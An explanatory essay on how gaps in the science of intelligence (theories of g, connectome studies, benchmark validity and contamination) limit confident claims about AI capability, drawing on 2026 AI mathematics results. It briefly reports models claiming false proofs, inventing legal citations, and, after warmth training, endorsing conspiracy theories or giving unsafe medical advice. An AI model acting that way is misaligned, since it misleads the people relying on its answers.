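# How limits in scientific understanding of intelligence constrain confident claims about AI capability

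## What a claim about AI capability asserts and where theory comes in

Claims about AI capability are statements about what AI systems can do, cannot do, or will soon be able to do. Companies make them when they release a product, scientists when they report an experiment, and governments when they decide which systems to regulate. Psychologists have not agreed on a theory of human intelligence, nor have computer scientists agreed on one for machines. People who make these claims therefore rely mostly on test scores and striking achievements, and they often draw opposite conclusions from the same achievement.

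A mathematical result from 2026 shows how this happens. On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He arranged the points in a suitably scaled square grid and got slightly more than n pairs. The number was n to the power 1 + c/log log n, where c is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI (2026) added that the mathematician Will Sawin had since shown that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers, and the model replaced these with a sequence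 of richer number systems from algebraic number theory. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) checked the argument, simplified it and added comments.

They agreed that the proof was correct, but interpretations of it differed. One of the nine, the number theorist Arul Shankar, wrote that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". *The Infinite Monkeys Aren't Random Anymore* (2026), a Washington University in St. Louis essay by a mathematician who had read the paper, treats the result as recombination, in which the model assembled known pieces that nobody had bothered to put together. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, also among the nine, at first mistakenly thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening considering that it might soon be all over for mathematicians,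 and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had found a counterexample.

### Four kinds of claim

A result claim is a claim that a system did a particular thing, in this case that an OpenAI model produced a valid disproof. Checking it requires mathematics but no theory of how the model works. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. A reader can therefore be sure of the theorem without knowing what kind of thing Claude is.

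Even a claim about a result requires some judgement about who or what produced it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* attributed the unit distance disproof to "a straightforward query to a chatbot". The Washington University in St. Louis essay notes that an automated grading pipeline read the model's output before any person did, and infers that OpenAI was probably sampling many attempts and keeping those that passed.

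A reliability claim is about how often a system succeeds at a defined class of tasks under stated conditions. A single success is not enough to establish that rate. Melanie Matchett Wood, writing in Alon and colleagues, warned that the result leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so calculating a rate would require at least the number of attempts and the number of false proofs. Weeks later, a test called First Proof did provide a success rate. The best model scored 6 out of 10 on research problems it had not seen before, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). That score applies only to the models of June 2026, and it is imprecise. If the ten problems were a random draw from a larger class, the usual 95% interval for the success rate on that class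 would run from about 31% to 83%. Nobody can draw at random from all of research mathematics, so generalizing from the score requires an assumption about which other problems resemble the ten.

An ability claim is a claim that a system has a general capacity, such as reasoning, that explains its successes and will carry over to new tasks. Shankar's remark is one. OpenAI made another when it said the proof demonstrates "the depth of reasoning these systems now support", and on that basis it expected useful abilities in biology, physics and medicine. But more than one capacity would explain the same proof. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, credited the model with superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast array of techniques. A system with only those strengths would do well on problems that can be solved with a known technique from another field, but might do badly on others.

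Gowers sketched a way to tell such explanations apart. Suppose that an expert could reconstruct a proof in time t after receiving a hint k bits long. Without the hint, the expert could try all 2^k possible hints of that length, so a rough measure of the proof's difficulty is 2^k + t. Gowers guessed that the unit distance disproof needs only a short hint, beginning with the advice to look for a counterexample. He thought that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would need a much longer one. A model that could find only proofs with short hints would have a narrower ability than Shankar's words suggest. Gowers admitted that he was "speculating wildly", and he put no figures on either proof. But we need some such account of what makes a task hard before a single proof can count for or against a claim about ability.

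Claims about AI ability often include a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind that proof to generalise to anything with a definite test, including the improvement of AI itself. Yudkowsky argued that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so it is hard to say that AI was merely solving famous problems that happened to suit it. This weakens one rival explanation, but the claim that the methods will generalise to everything testable goes much further, and the proof alone does not establish it.

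A limit claim says that a system, or a whole kind of system, cannot do something. For example, the Washington University in St. Louis essay tentatively suggests that some problems need ideas found nowhere in the training data, and that no search through existing proofs will produce them. A failed attempt is weak support for such a claim, since somebody else may succeed with another prompt or more computing time. Strong support would be a reason why untried attempts would fail too. Gowers doubts that anyone will find such a reason in mathematics. He thinks people might at most show that they still do some things more efficiently than current models. Limit claims can also become outdated quickly. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The Riemann proof came three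 months later, though it had an experienced mathematician behind it.

### How developers train and test language models

Most of the disputed systems are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers first cut a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A training algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it reduces the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true next token. To write an answer, the trained system picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

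In further training, called reinforcement learning, people or other programs score the model's answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many recent models also write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Programmers don't write in rules for doing algebra at any stage. The simple training objective produces complex behaviour, and Park (2026) writes in *Automation Without Understanding* that researchers have no systematic mathematical theory of how large networks form concepts or which kinds of reasoning will appear at a given scale.

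To find out what a model can do, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score always depends on more than the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what else an evaluator has to specify, including the prompt template, the tools, the sampling settings and the token limit. Much of this is part of the harness, the software around a model during a test.

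A result can depend heavily on the harness, the software that runs the model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the unit distance problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the software carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts, and the run arrived at the same central approach as OpenAI's model. The run took place after OpenAI's announcement, so the researchers knew there was a counterexample to find. Whether Gemini has the ability, or only Gemini together with this software, depends on what counts as the system. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues recommend deciding what the system is before asking what it understands. They distinguish a trained model from the same model with tools and from a larger ensemble in which no single part need understand anything.

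Conditions also matter because a system's performance, which is what it does on a test, can fall short of its competence, which is what it can do under good conditions. The mathematician in the Washington University in St. Louis essay gave a public model an open problem, and the model produced a summary of the literature that described the problem as unsolved. The mathematician then told it to act as a researcher, skip the survey, propose lemmas and look for the point where the standard methods fail. The model began to generate strategies and, over several runs, returned to one reformulation of the problem. The wording of the prompt was an auxiliary factor, something other than the ability under test that changes the outcome. This was one person's informal trial, and the problem stayed open, but it shows how easily an observer could have mistaken the first performance for the limit of the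 model's competence.

### The argument for lower confidence

The central argument about such claims has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Ability claims and limit claims go beyond the observed cases.
2. Something must license the step from the observed cases to the others.
3. For human test-takers, background knowledge about how people work licenses it.
4. For AI systems, that kind of knowledge is thin.
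5. So the same test result should give less confidence in an ability or limit claim about an AI system than in one about a person.

The first premise holds even if ability is nothing but successful behaviour, because that behaviour includes cases outside the test. Chen and colleagues test the opposing idea, that a good score simply is the ability, on two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test items right. The other computes half of g times t squared, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Anyone who equates understanding with the score must rank the table higher, even though only the formula gives an answer for a time that nobody recorded.

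On the second premise, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares an inference from a score to a bridge that can collapse if any one of its spans fails. A broader conclusion needs more spans. One of them is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

The third premise can hold without a finished theory of the human mind, which nobody has. People need only be alike enough, and familiar enough, for a test result to be evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Long experience with schools, examinations and workplaces gives some assurance that they are.

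One argument for the fourth premise is that experts disagree so widely. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, gives examples. One group of researchers judged that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, could reasonably count as an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at about human level. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that current systems were not even as smart as a household cat. Nguyen argues that the two sides mean different things by intelligence, and if so, more test results alone will not resolve their disagreement. Nguyen also grants that researchers can predict some things about neural networks, such as that more computing power tends to improve performance. Such predictions mostly hold within closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity describes the motion of both a falling stone and the Moon.

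A good track record can stand in for a theory, but only for cases like those in the record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and their record supported its use for similar patients and doses. People who make ability claims about AI usually want to extend them to new kinds of task, and developers replace models so often that one model's record may not apply to the next. The conclusion is only that an AI's score justifies less confidence in an ability claim than the same score would in a person. That confidence may still be considerable, and the conclusion does not apply to result claims.

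### The same bar exam score from a person and a model

Suppose a law graduate and an LLM get the same passing score on the bar exam, which most American states require new lawyers to pass. An employer will take the graduate's score as a sign that she will also do things the exam barely tests, such as notice a gap in a client's story, remember what the client told her days earlier, and admit when she does not know the law. In people, these abilities and habits tend to accompany the legal knowledge that the exam tests, and the profession has seen how generations of successful candidates went on to perform. It has no such experience with the model. The model may have trained on many past questions and their answers, and it may write a sound essay on negligence and then cite a case that does not exist.

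Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes the difference precise. A pass should multiply the odds that a candidate can practise law by the rate at which able candidates pass, divided by the rate at which unable ones do. If, for illustration, half of graduates are able, and 90% of the able ones and 10% of the unable ones pass, then a graduate who passes has a 90% probability of being able. For the model, nobody knows the second rate, because nobody knows how many ways there are to pass the exam without being able to practise. If that rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90% and the other figures stay the same, the probability that the model is able could be anywhere from 90% down to 50%, the same as before the exam.

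A fail is hard to interpret for the same reason. On these figures, a graduate who fails has a 90% chance of lacking the ability. But an able model might fail because the harness cut its essays short, and we can conclude little from the failure unless we know how often such faults happen.

A law firm could test the model directly on the clients' stories and the rest, and each test would replace some of the missing background knowledge. How much of that knowledge can each kind of evidence supply in place of a theory? Does the argument limit denials that AI has an ability as much as claims that it does? The arithmetic is the same for a pass and a fail, but many sceptics hold that the burden of proof falls only on those who claim the ability exists.

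## What psychology and neuroscience know about natural intelligence

In people, different abilities tend to go together, which is why an employer can infer a good deal from a law graduate's exam score. Psychologists have measured this tendency for more than a century, and it is one of the best-established findings in their field. They still disagree about what causes it. Neuroscientists can look inside the brain, but they have trouble explaining behaviour even in a worm with 302 nerve cells.

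### The positive manifold and g

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others that seemed largely unrelated. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they show no such tendency. Later researchers found the positive manifold in many sets of tests, populations and cultures, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

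Psychologists summarise a table of correlations with factor analysis, a method that replaces many scores with a few underlying variables. The general factor, g, accounts for the largest share of the differences between people. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) reports that g usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, the standard measure of how widely scores are spread.

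The exact share of variance depends on the method and the tests. UK Biobank, a large British health study, gave its volunteers several short mental tests. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (2019) analysed four of them. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 55%, while the general factor from a factor analysis of the same tests accounted for 40%. The component's figure is higher because it includes some variance specific to each test, whereas the factor includes only variance the tests share. *Multifactorial structure of cognitive assessment tests in the UK Biobank* (2023) used nine measures from the same project, and the first component accounted for only 32%. Two of the measures, reaction time and a game of matching pairs, were almost unrelated to the general factor.

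Despite this variation, g predicts outcomes outside the tests that define it, including school achievement, job performance, income and even longevity, according to Conway and colleagues. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* (2018) cites the psychologist Arthur Jensen's finding about subtests of the Wechsler scale, a widely used intelligence test. The more strongly a subtest correlated with g, the better it generally predicted school grades and class rank. What remains of the scores after researchers remove g also has some predictive power. But Howard Gardner's theory of many separate intelligences, the main rival to g, has little evidence behind it, according to *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026), which calls the existence of g "largely undisputed".

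Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a hypothesized single mental capacity that causes the regularity. The evidence so far establishes only psychometric g.

### Four explanations of g

The most popular explanation for why every pair of tests correlates is that psychological g is real, meaning that people differ in one general ability and every test draws on it. Spearman thought of this ability as a kind of mental energy. Others have identified it with mental speed, working memory (the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds), control of attention, or the functioning of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. The proposal is simple and fits the correlations, but psychologists still don't agree on what the ability is.

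In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations between test scores do not require a general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose there are 1,000 such processes and that people vary equally in each. Each test uses a random fraction p of the processes, and a test score is the sum of the processes used. If p is 0.3, each test uses 300 processes, and its scores have a variance of 300 units. Two tests share, on average, 30% of their processes, or 90. Only those 90 make the two scores vary together, so the correlation is 90/300, or 0.3. For N processes, the correlation is p²N/pN, which equals p.

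If five tests are each rescaled to have a variance of 1, their total variance is 5. When every pair correlates at p, the first principal component is the sum of the five scores divided by √5. The sum has a variance of 5 + 20p, because each test contributes 1 and each of the ten pairs contributes 2p. Dividing the sum by √5 divides its variance by 5, so the component has a variance of 1 + 4p, which is (1 + 4p)/5 of the total.

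| | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Processes used by each test | 300 | 500 |
| Processes shared by two tests, on average | 90 | 250 |
| Correlation between two tests | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Share of variance carried by the first factor | 44% | 60% |
| Processes used by all five tests, on average | about 2 | about 31 |

Both shares fall within the range that psychologists find in people. Yet the model contains no general ability, and hardly any process is used in all five tests. A model with a general ability can produce the same table of correlations. If each score is √p times that ability plus something specific to the test, every pair again correlates at p. Nobody can distinguish the two models using these correlations alone, and Conway and colleagues report that simulations by David Bartholomew and others led to the same conclusion.

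When researchers extract g from different sets of tests, the resulting factors correlate above 0.95, as Krakauer notes. Defenders of psychological g can also cite this as evidence that the factors measure the same thing, but Thomson's model can also produce such high correlations. If two batteries each have k tests, their total scores correlate at kp/(1 + (k − 1)p), which is 0.95 for k = 20 and p = 0.5. With enough tests, each battery samples almost the whole pool of processes, so the totals agree even though the pool contains nothing general.

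Thomson's model also has weaknesses. He never said which psychological processes the bonds were, and random sampling does not explain why verbal tests correlate more with other verbal tests than with spatial ones. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) sets out a clear prediction of the model, that the positive correlations would disappear if psychologists could build tests that each measured only one thing. But nobody seems able to build such tests.

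A third account, mutualism, holds that abilities become correlated because they help each other grow as a person develops. A larger vocabulary may help a child follow an argument, and practice with arguments may in turn add to the child's vocabulary. As a simplified example, suppose two abilities start out unrelated, and each ends up at its own independent level plus one fifth of the other's final level. The two final levels will then correlate at 2 × 0.2/(1 + 0.2²), or about 0.38.

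Direct evidence for mutualism is hard to get because researchers have to follow the same children over time. Ren and colleagues tested 160 schoolchildren in China three times and concluded that skill at learning associations and skill at solving unfamiliar problems reinforced each other. A later comment, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026), used simulated reanalyses to argue that the data do not settle the matter.

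Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory keeps Thomson's idea of overlap but makes the sampling systematic. Some processes are specific to a domain, such as handling shapes or words. Others belong to executive attention, which keeps a goal in mind and shuts out distractions. No single process is used in every item, but many kinds of test require executive processes, and fewer require any given domain-specific one. The overlap is therefore greatest where executive attention is involved.

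The mathematical version adds a bottleneck. A person has some probability of coping with each domain that an item calls on, and the probability of solving the item is the product of these. A strong process can make up for a weak one only within the same domain. If a puzzle needs spatial skill and executive attention, a person with a 90% chance of managing the spatial part and a 50% chance of managing the attention part will solve it 45% of the time. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50%. A weakness in executive attention would therefore lower scores on many different tests.

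This version explains why broad verbal and spatial abilities appear at a level between single tests and g. Of the overlap accounts, it is also the most specific about psychology, but Conway and colleagues admit that they cannot yet say exactly what the executive processes are or how they relate. When they reanalysed three older datasets, the results did not match the pattern in their simulation. They attribute this largely to problems with the earlier studies' methods. That may be right, but it leaves the theory without a clear test.

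All four accounts concern differences between people, and g may reveal little about what happens within any one person's mind. *Beyond Structure and Change* (2026), a study of children's intellectual development, found that g was a robust summary of how far children had developed but did not by itself organise change within each child. In some phases of development, attention and executive control were important for further change, and in others reasoning was the main bottleneck.

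### What neuroscientists can and cannot explain

More data may not be enough for neuroscientists to find the mechanism of intelligence. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so a computer could simulate the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal with three behaviours: booting the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

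Neuroscientists often study damage to the brain to learn what its parts do. Jonas and Kording tried this approach on a simulated microprocessor, disabling its transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three video games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Each of these 385 is part of some simple operation, such as adding two bits, that one game needs while it starts up and another does not. A careless researcher could still conclude from these results that a few of the transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

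Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as some visual neurons respond to particular sights, but these transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. An analysis of which regions influenced which others found some real connections, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers (both hold numbers during a calculation). When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of them matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those matches were correct, but they did not reveal how the chip fetches, decodes and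 carries out an instruction, which is what electrical engineering students learn.

How much this tells us about brains is debatable. Jonas and Kording stress that a brain is not a processor, and they deliberately used standard tools in a naive way. They also thought the damage experiment would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. But the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it behaves the same way every time, and the experimenters could record everything. They showed that these methods can produce results that look like findings about the brain while the researcher still does not understand the system, but not that better methods will fail. Kerstjens and Zador suggest a different approach in *Could a computer scientist build a brain?* A genome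 is too small to list every connection in a large brain, so they ask what compact set of building instructions could produce such a brain, and hope to recover its design that way.

Researchers have something close to the chip's circuit diagram for a real nervous system, that of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They published the first map of its wiring, or connectome, about 40 years ago. The worm has 302 neurons, and the version of the map that modellers commonly use includes 6,393 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next, and 890 direct electrical junctions. This makes the worm a good test of whether a wiring diagram is enough to explain behaviour.

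Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring diagram predicts how signals travel. In 113 worms, they switched on single neurons in the head with light and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. Then they built a simulation from the wiring and compared its predictions with the measurements. Directly connected neurons were more likely than others to influence each other, but across all pairs the simulation's predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. Agreement remained poor even when the researchers adjusted the strength and direction of each connection to fit the measurements. Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on cells they aren't wired to.

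The gap has since narrowed but not closed. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model that reproduces the activity of the neurons that control the worm's most common movements, but notes that relatively little is known about how the neurons between the senses and the muscles make decisions together. Sar, Patton and colleagues still called the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour "unresolved" in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (September 2026).

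A model can behave like an animal without working like one. Tuthill and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body, and used reinforcement learning to train a further network to turn the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so nothing in the worm's wiring could have evolved to produce this walking, and the team concluded that we can learn nothing about either animal from the exercise.

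Wiring diagrams are still useful. In *Connectomes* (2026), Kyllmann and Keesey review cases in which fruit fly researchers made predictions from the wiring and later confirmed them. For example, the diagram revealed a third subtype of a neuron called Dm3 in the fly's visual system, and its connections suggested a circuit for detecting shapes. Recordings from living flies later confirmed this. So neuroscientists can explain some circuits, and they do better when they combine the wiring with other evidence. They can't yet explain a whole animal's behaviour, let alone human reasoning.

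They also disagree about what an explanation would look like. In November 2026, two researchers debated whether AI models that predict brain activity will help to explain it (*Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, The Transmitter, 2026). The following month, The Transmitter published an argument between two neuroscientists and a philosopher over whether, and in what sense, brains compute (*Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?*, 2026).

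### Disagreement about the word "intelligence"

A theory of intelligence would also need agreement on what it is meant to explain, but *The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019) finds little consensus on what intelligence is or how to measure it. People associate intelligence with solving hard problems, reasoning reliably and thinking fast, and they also recognise social, mathematical and spatial kinds. The paper concludes that the everyday notion "may not pick out a single neatly defined cognitive capability". If so, there may be no single answer to whether a machine is intelligent, even for someone who knows everything about the machine.

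The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to be more precise, defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Shevlin and colleagues favour a similar definition that emphasises learning and flexibility, in which a generally intelligent creature can apply the same core mental resources to many different tasks. By that standard, a crow that solves new problems with tools has some general intelligence, while a program that plays only Go has none, however well it plays.

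These definitions concern how much an individual can do, whereas g describes how people's scores vary together. If everyone could suddenly score 20 points more on every test, people would probably be more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition, but the correlations between tests and g's share of the variance would not change. The statistical evidence for g therefore cannot show how intelligent humans are as a species or what level a machine would have to reach.

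### Measuring before understanding

A measure can still be useful when no one knows how it works. A psychologist who doesn't know what causes g can use it to predict how a pupil will do at school, then check the prediction. A UK Biobank study, *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (2026), calculated g from four tests in 76,783 people and found that it correlated with tests not used to calculate it. The correlations were at least 0.41 in absolute value.

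The reply is correct about people, but a measure's good record does not show in which new cases it will fail. A mercury thermometer is no use below about −39°C, because mercury freezes there. Users who didn't know how it worked could not predict this from its good record in warmer weather, and would have to find out by comparing it with another instrument.

Changing the setting of a test can change what it seems to show, even within one species. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) describes a standard laboratory task in which mice choose between two options. Mice typically need 10,000 trials over three to six weeks to learn the task, and they level off at about 67% correct. When researchers let mice roam freely in a maze with 63 junctions, the animals learned an efficient route to a reward in a few hours, after finding the reward only about ten times.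 A scientist who had seen only the first task would have badly underestimated what mice can learn, although the two tasks differ in too many ways for the comparison to give a mouse's true speed of learning.

Comparisons between species are harder still. Most people have similar senses, memories and bodies, so the same test can be fair to nearly all of them. Shevlin and colleagues point out that animals differ too much for this. A test in which an animal must recognise itself in a mirror suits only species with good eyesight. An animal may also fail a reasoning test because it lacks the self-control to resist grabbing at the food. Machines don't have even the shared evolutionary history that connects us to other animals.

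### Giving a human test to a machine

A model's score on an intelligence test designed for people can support a claim about how reliably the model answers similar questions. We can infer more from a person's score, but only because of correlations found in people, as with the bar exam.

If two tests correlate at 0.5 in the human population, the best guess for a person who scores two standard deviations above average on one (roughly the top 2%) is that they will score one standard deviation above average on the other (roughly the top 16%). That correlation comes from testing many people on both, and no fact about human beings makes it apply to machines. To find out how well one ability predicts another in AI systems, researchers have to collect scores from AI systems, as Krakauer has begun to do.

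One of the oldest items in intelligence testing asks a person to listen to a string of digits and repeat them backwards. In people this is a reasonable sign of wider ability, because it draws on working memory, which correlates strongly with g. A few lines of computer code can reverse a million digits and do nothing else. The code's success isn't a sign of wider ability, because the code isn't subject to the memory limit that makes the test informative about people.

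Each of the four accounts of g gives a reason for caution in interpreting a machine's test score. If g is a single capacity, a machine might have reached its score without it. On Thomson's model, the score shows only that the machine has some set of processes sufficient to answer those questions. If mutualism is correct, human abilities correlate because they develop together in childhood, and a language model's abilities develop very differently. If the correlations come from bottlenecks in executive attention, they should carry over only to machines with similar bottlenecks. Because psychologists have not settled which account is right, nobody can say which differences between a person and a machine matter most for interpreting the score.

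The same ignorance weakens many claims that AI lacks an ability. A model may fail a test because of an auxiliary factor, as the animal did when it could not resist the food. Arguing that a machine cannot reason because it does not work as a brain does requires knowing which features of the brain reasoning depends on, and neuroscientists cannot yet say. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue in *Modern Alchemy* that correlations or structural similarities between artificial networks and brains do not show that the two work in the same way, because very different mechanisms can carry out the same computation. But this also means that a difference in mechanism does not by itself show that a machine lacks the ability.

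## What benchmark scores show about underlying ability

Developers publish benchmark results with each new model, and public leaderboards list results for thousands of models. Those results reveal an ability only if the benchmarks have construct validity, meaning they measure what their makers say they do. Psychologists developed this concept for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

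### From a phenomenon to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a chain with four links. The phenomenon is what the benchmark's makers want to measure, such as reasoning. The task is what they ask a model to do, and the metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a number. The claim is what they then conclude about the phenomenon. A fault at any link can make the claim false.

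They trace the chain from phenomenon to task to metric in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to answer word problems that need only basic arithmetic. One might ask how much a baker earns from 14 loaves at $3 and 6 cakes at $12. The metric is exact match, so the model gets the point only if its final answer is 114, regardless of its working.

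A task chosen to measure one ability can require others too. GSM8K's makers said its problems are difficult because they require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but a single score does not distinguish a model that misread a question from one that did not realise it had to add two products. A model might also reason correctly but multiply wrongly, so the makers gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would instead have the benchmark ask for an expression such as 14 × 3 + 6 × 12, which the scoring program would evaluate. Otherwise, one model may beat another only because its developer supplied a calculator.

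They consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions, but are more doubtful when people treat it as a measure of logical reasoning. The same score can be stronger evidence for a narrow claim than for a broad one, so calling a benchmark valid means little without specifying the claim.

GSM8K is a fairly good case. To assess benchmarks in general, 29 experts coded 445 of them for the review, all from articles at leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024.

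| Link in the chain | What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Phenomenon | A definition that experts contest | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Task | Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Metric | Exact match, at least for some questions | 81.3% |
| Metric | Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
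| Claim | Evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

The first two rows together imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks measured something with a widely agreed definition. In addition, 12.3% of the benchmarks relied solely on convenience samples, meaning whatever questions were easy to get, and another 27.0% relied on them in part. A convenience sample can leave out part of the phenomenon being measured. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on them would not predict how well it handles harder numbers.

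Benchmark comparisons rarely include statistical tests, which is a problem because small differences between models are often noise. If a model gets 55% on a benchmark of 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 62%, so another model that scores 58% may be no better.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and when two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Almost half of the articles offered no evidence that their benchmarks were valid. Those benchmarks may still be valid, but readers can't assume that they are.

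### Contamination and faulty scoring

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data. The model can then answer those questions from memory. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems of some kind and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. It gets that quarter right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 25 + 45 = 70%. Someone who sees only the score cannot distinguish this model from one that has memorised nothing and can solve 70% of such problems. Contamination probably inflated scores on GSM8K, since models' scores fell significantly when researchers tested them on new questions of the same type.

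Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability even when developers don't cheat. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are public. Most developers do not track or disclose the overlap, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. Bean and colleagues describe how scores can also become inflated more slowly, as teams competing on one benchmark keep the techniques that raise its score. Over time, their methods come to fit that particular test, even if no model has seen a question. Benchmark makers can guard against direct contamination by holding some questions back, or by adding a unique string of characters to the files so that developers can find and remove them, but neither precaution prevents methods from gradually being fitted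 to the test.

Scoring can be faulty too. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard programming benchmark, gives a model a reported bug to fix in a real software project and checks the fix with automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful, according to the research group Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The *International AI Safety Report*, also published in February 2026, still included it among four benchmarks in a chart of leading systems' progress.

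Contamination raises a score, and tests that reject correct repairs lower it. If a tenth of the problems had such tests, a perfect programmer would score about 90%, and a model could score higher only by luck or by remembering the particular repair that the tests expect. Near 90%, then, a higher score might reflect more contamination instead of more skill. Well below 90%, nobody could tell whether a score was too high or too low without checking each question.

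### Tests and real use

A clean and correctly scored benchmark may still fail to predict what happens when people use a model. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. A metric that checks only whether code runs does not measure that effort.

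In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so a buyer who compared the scores would have seen no reason to prefer the original models.

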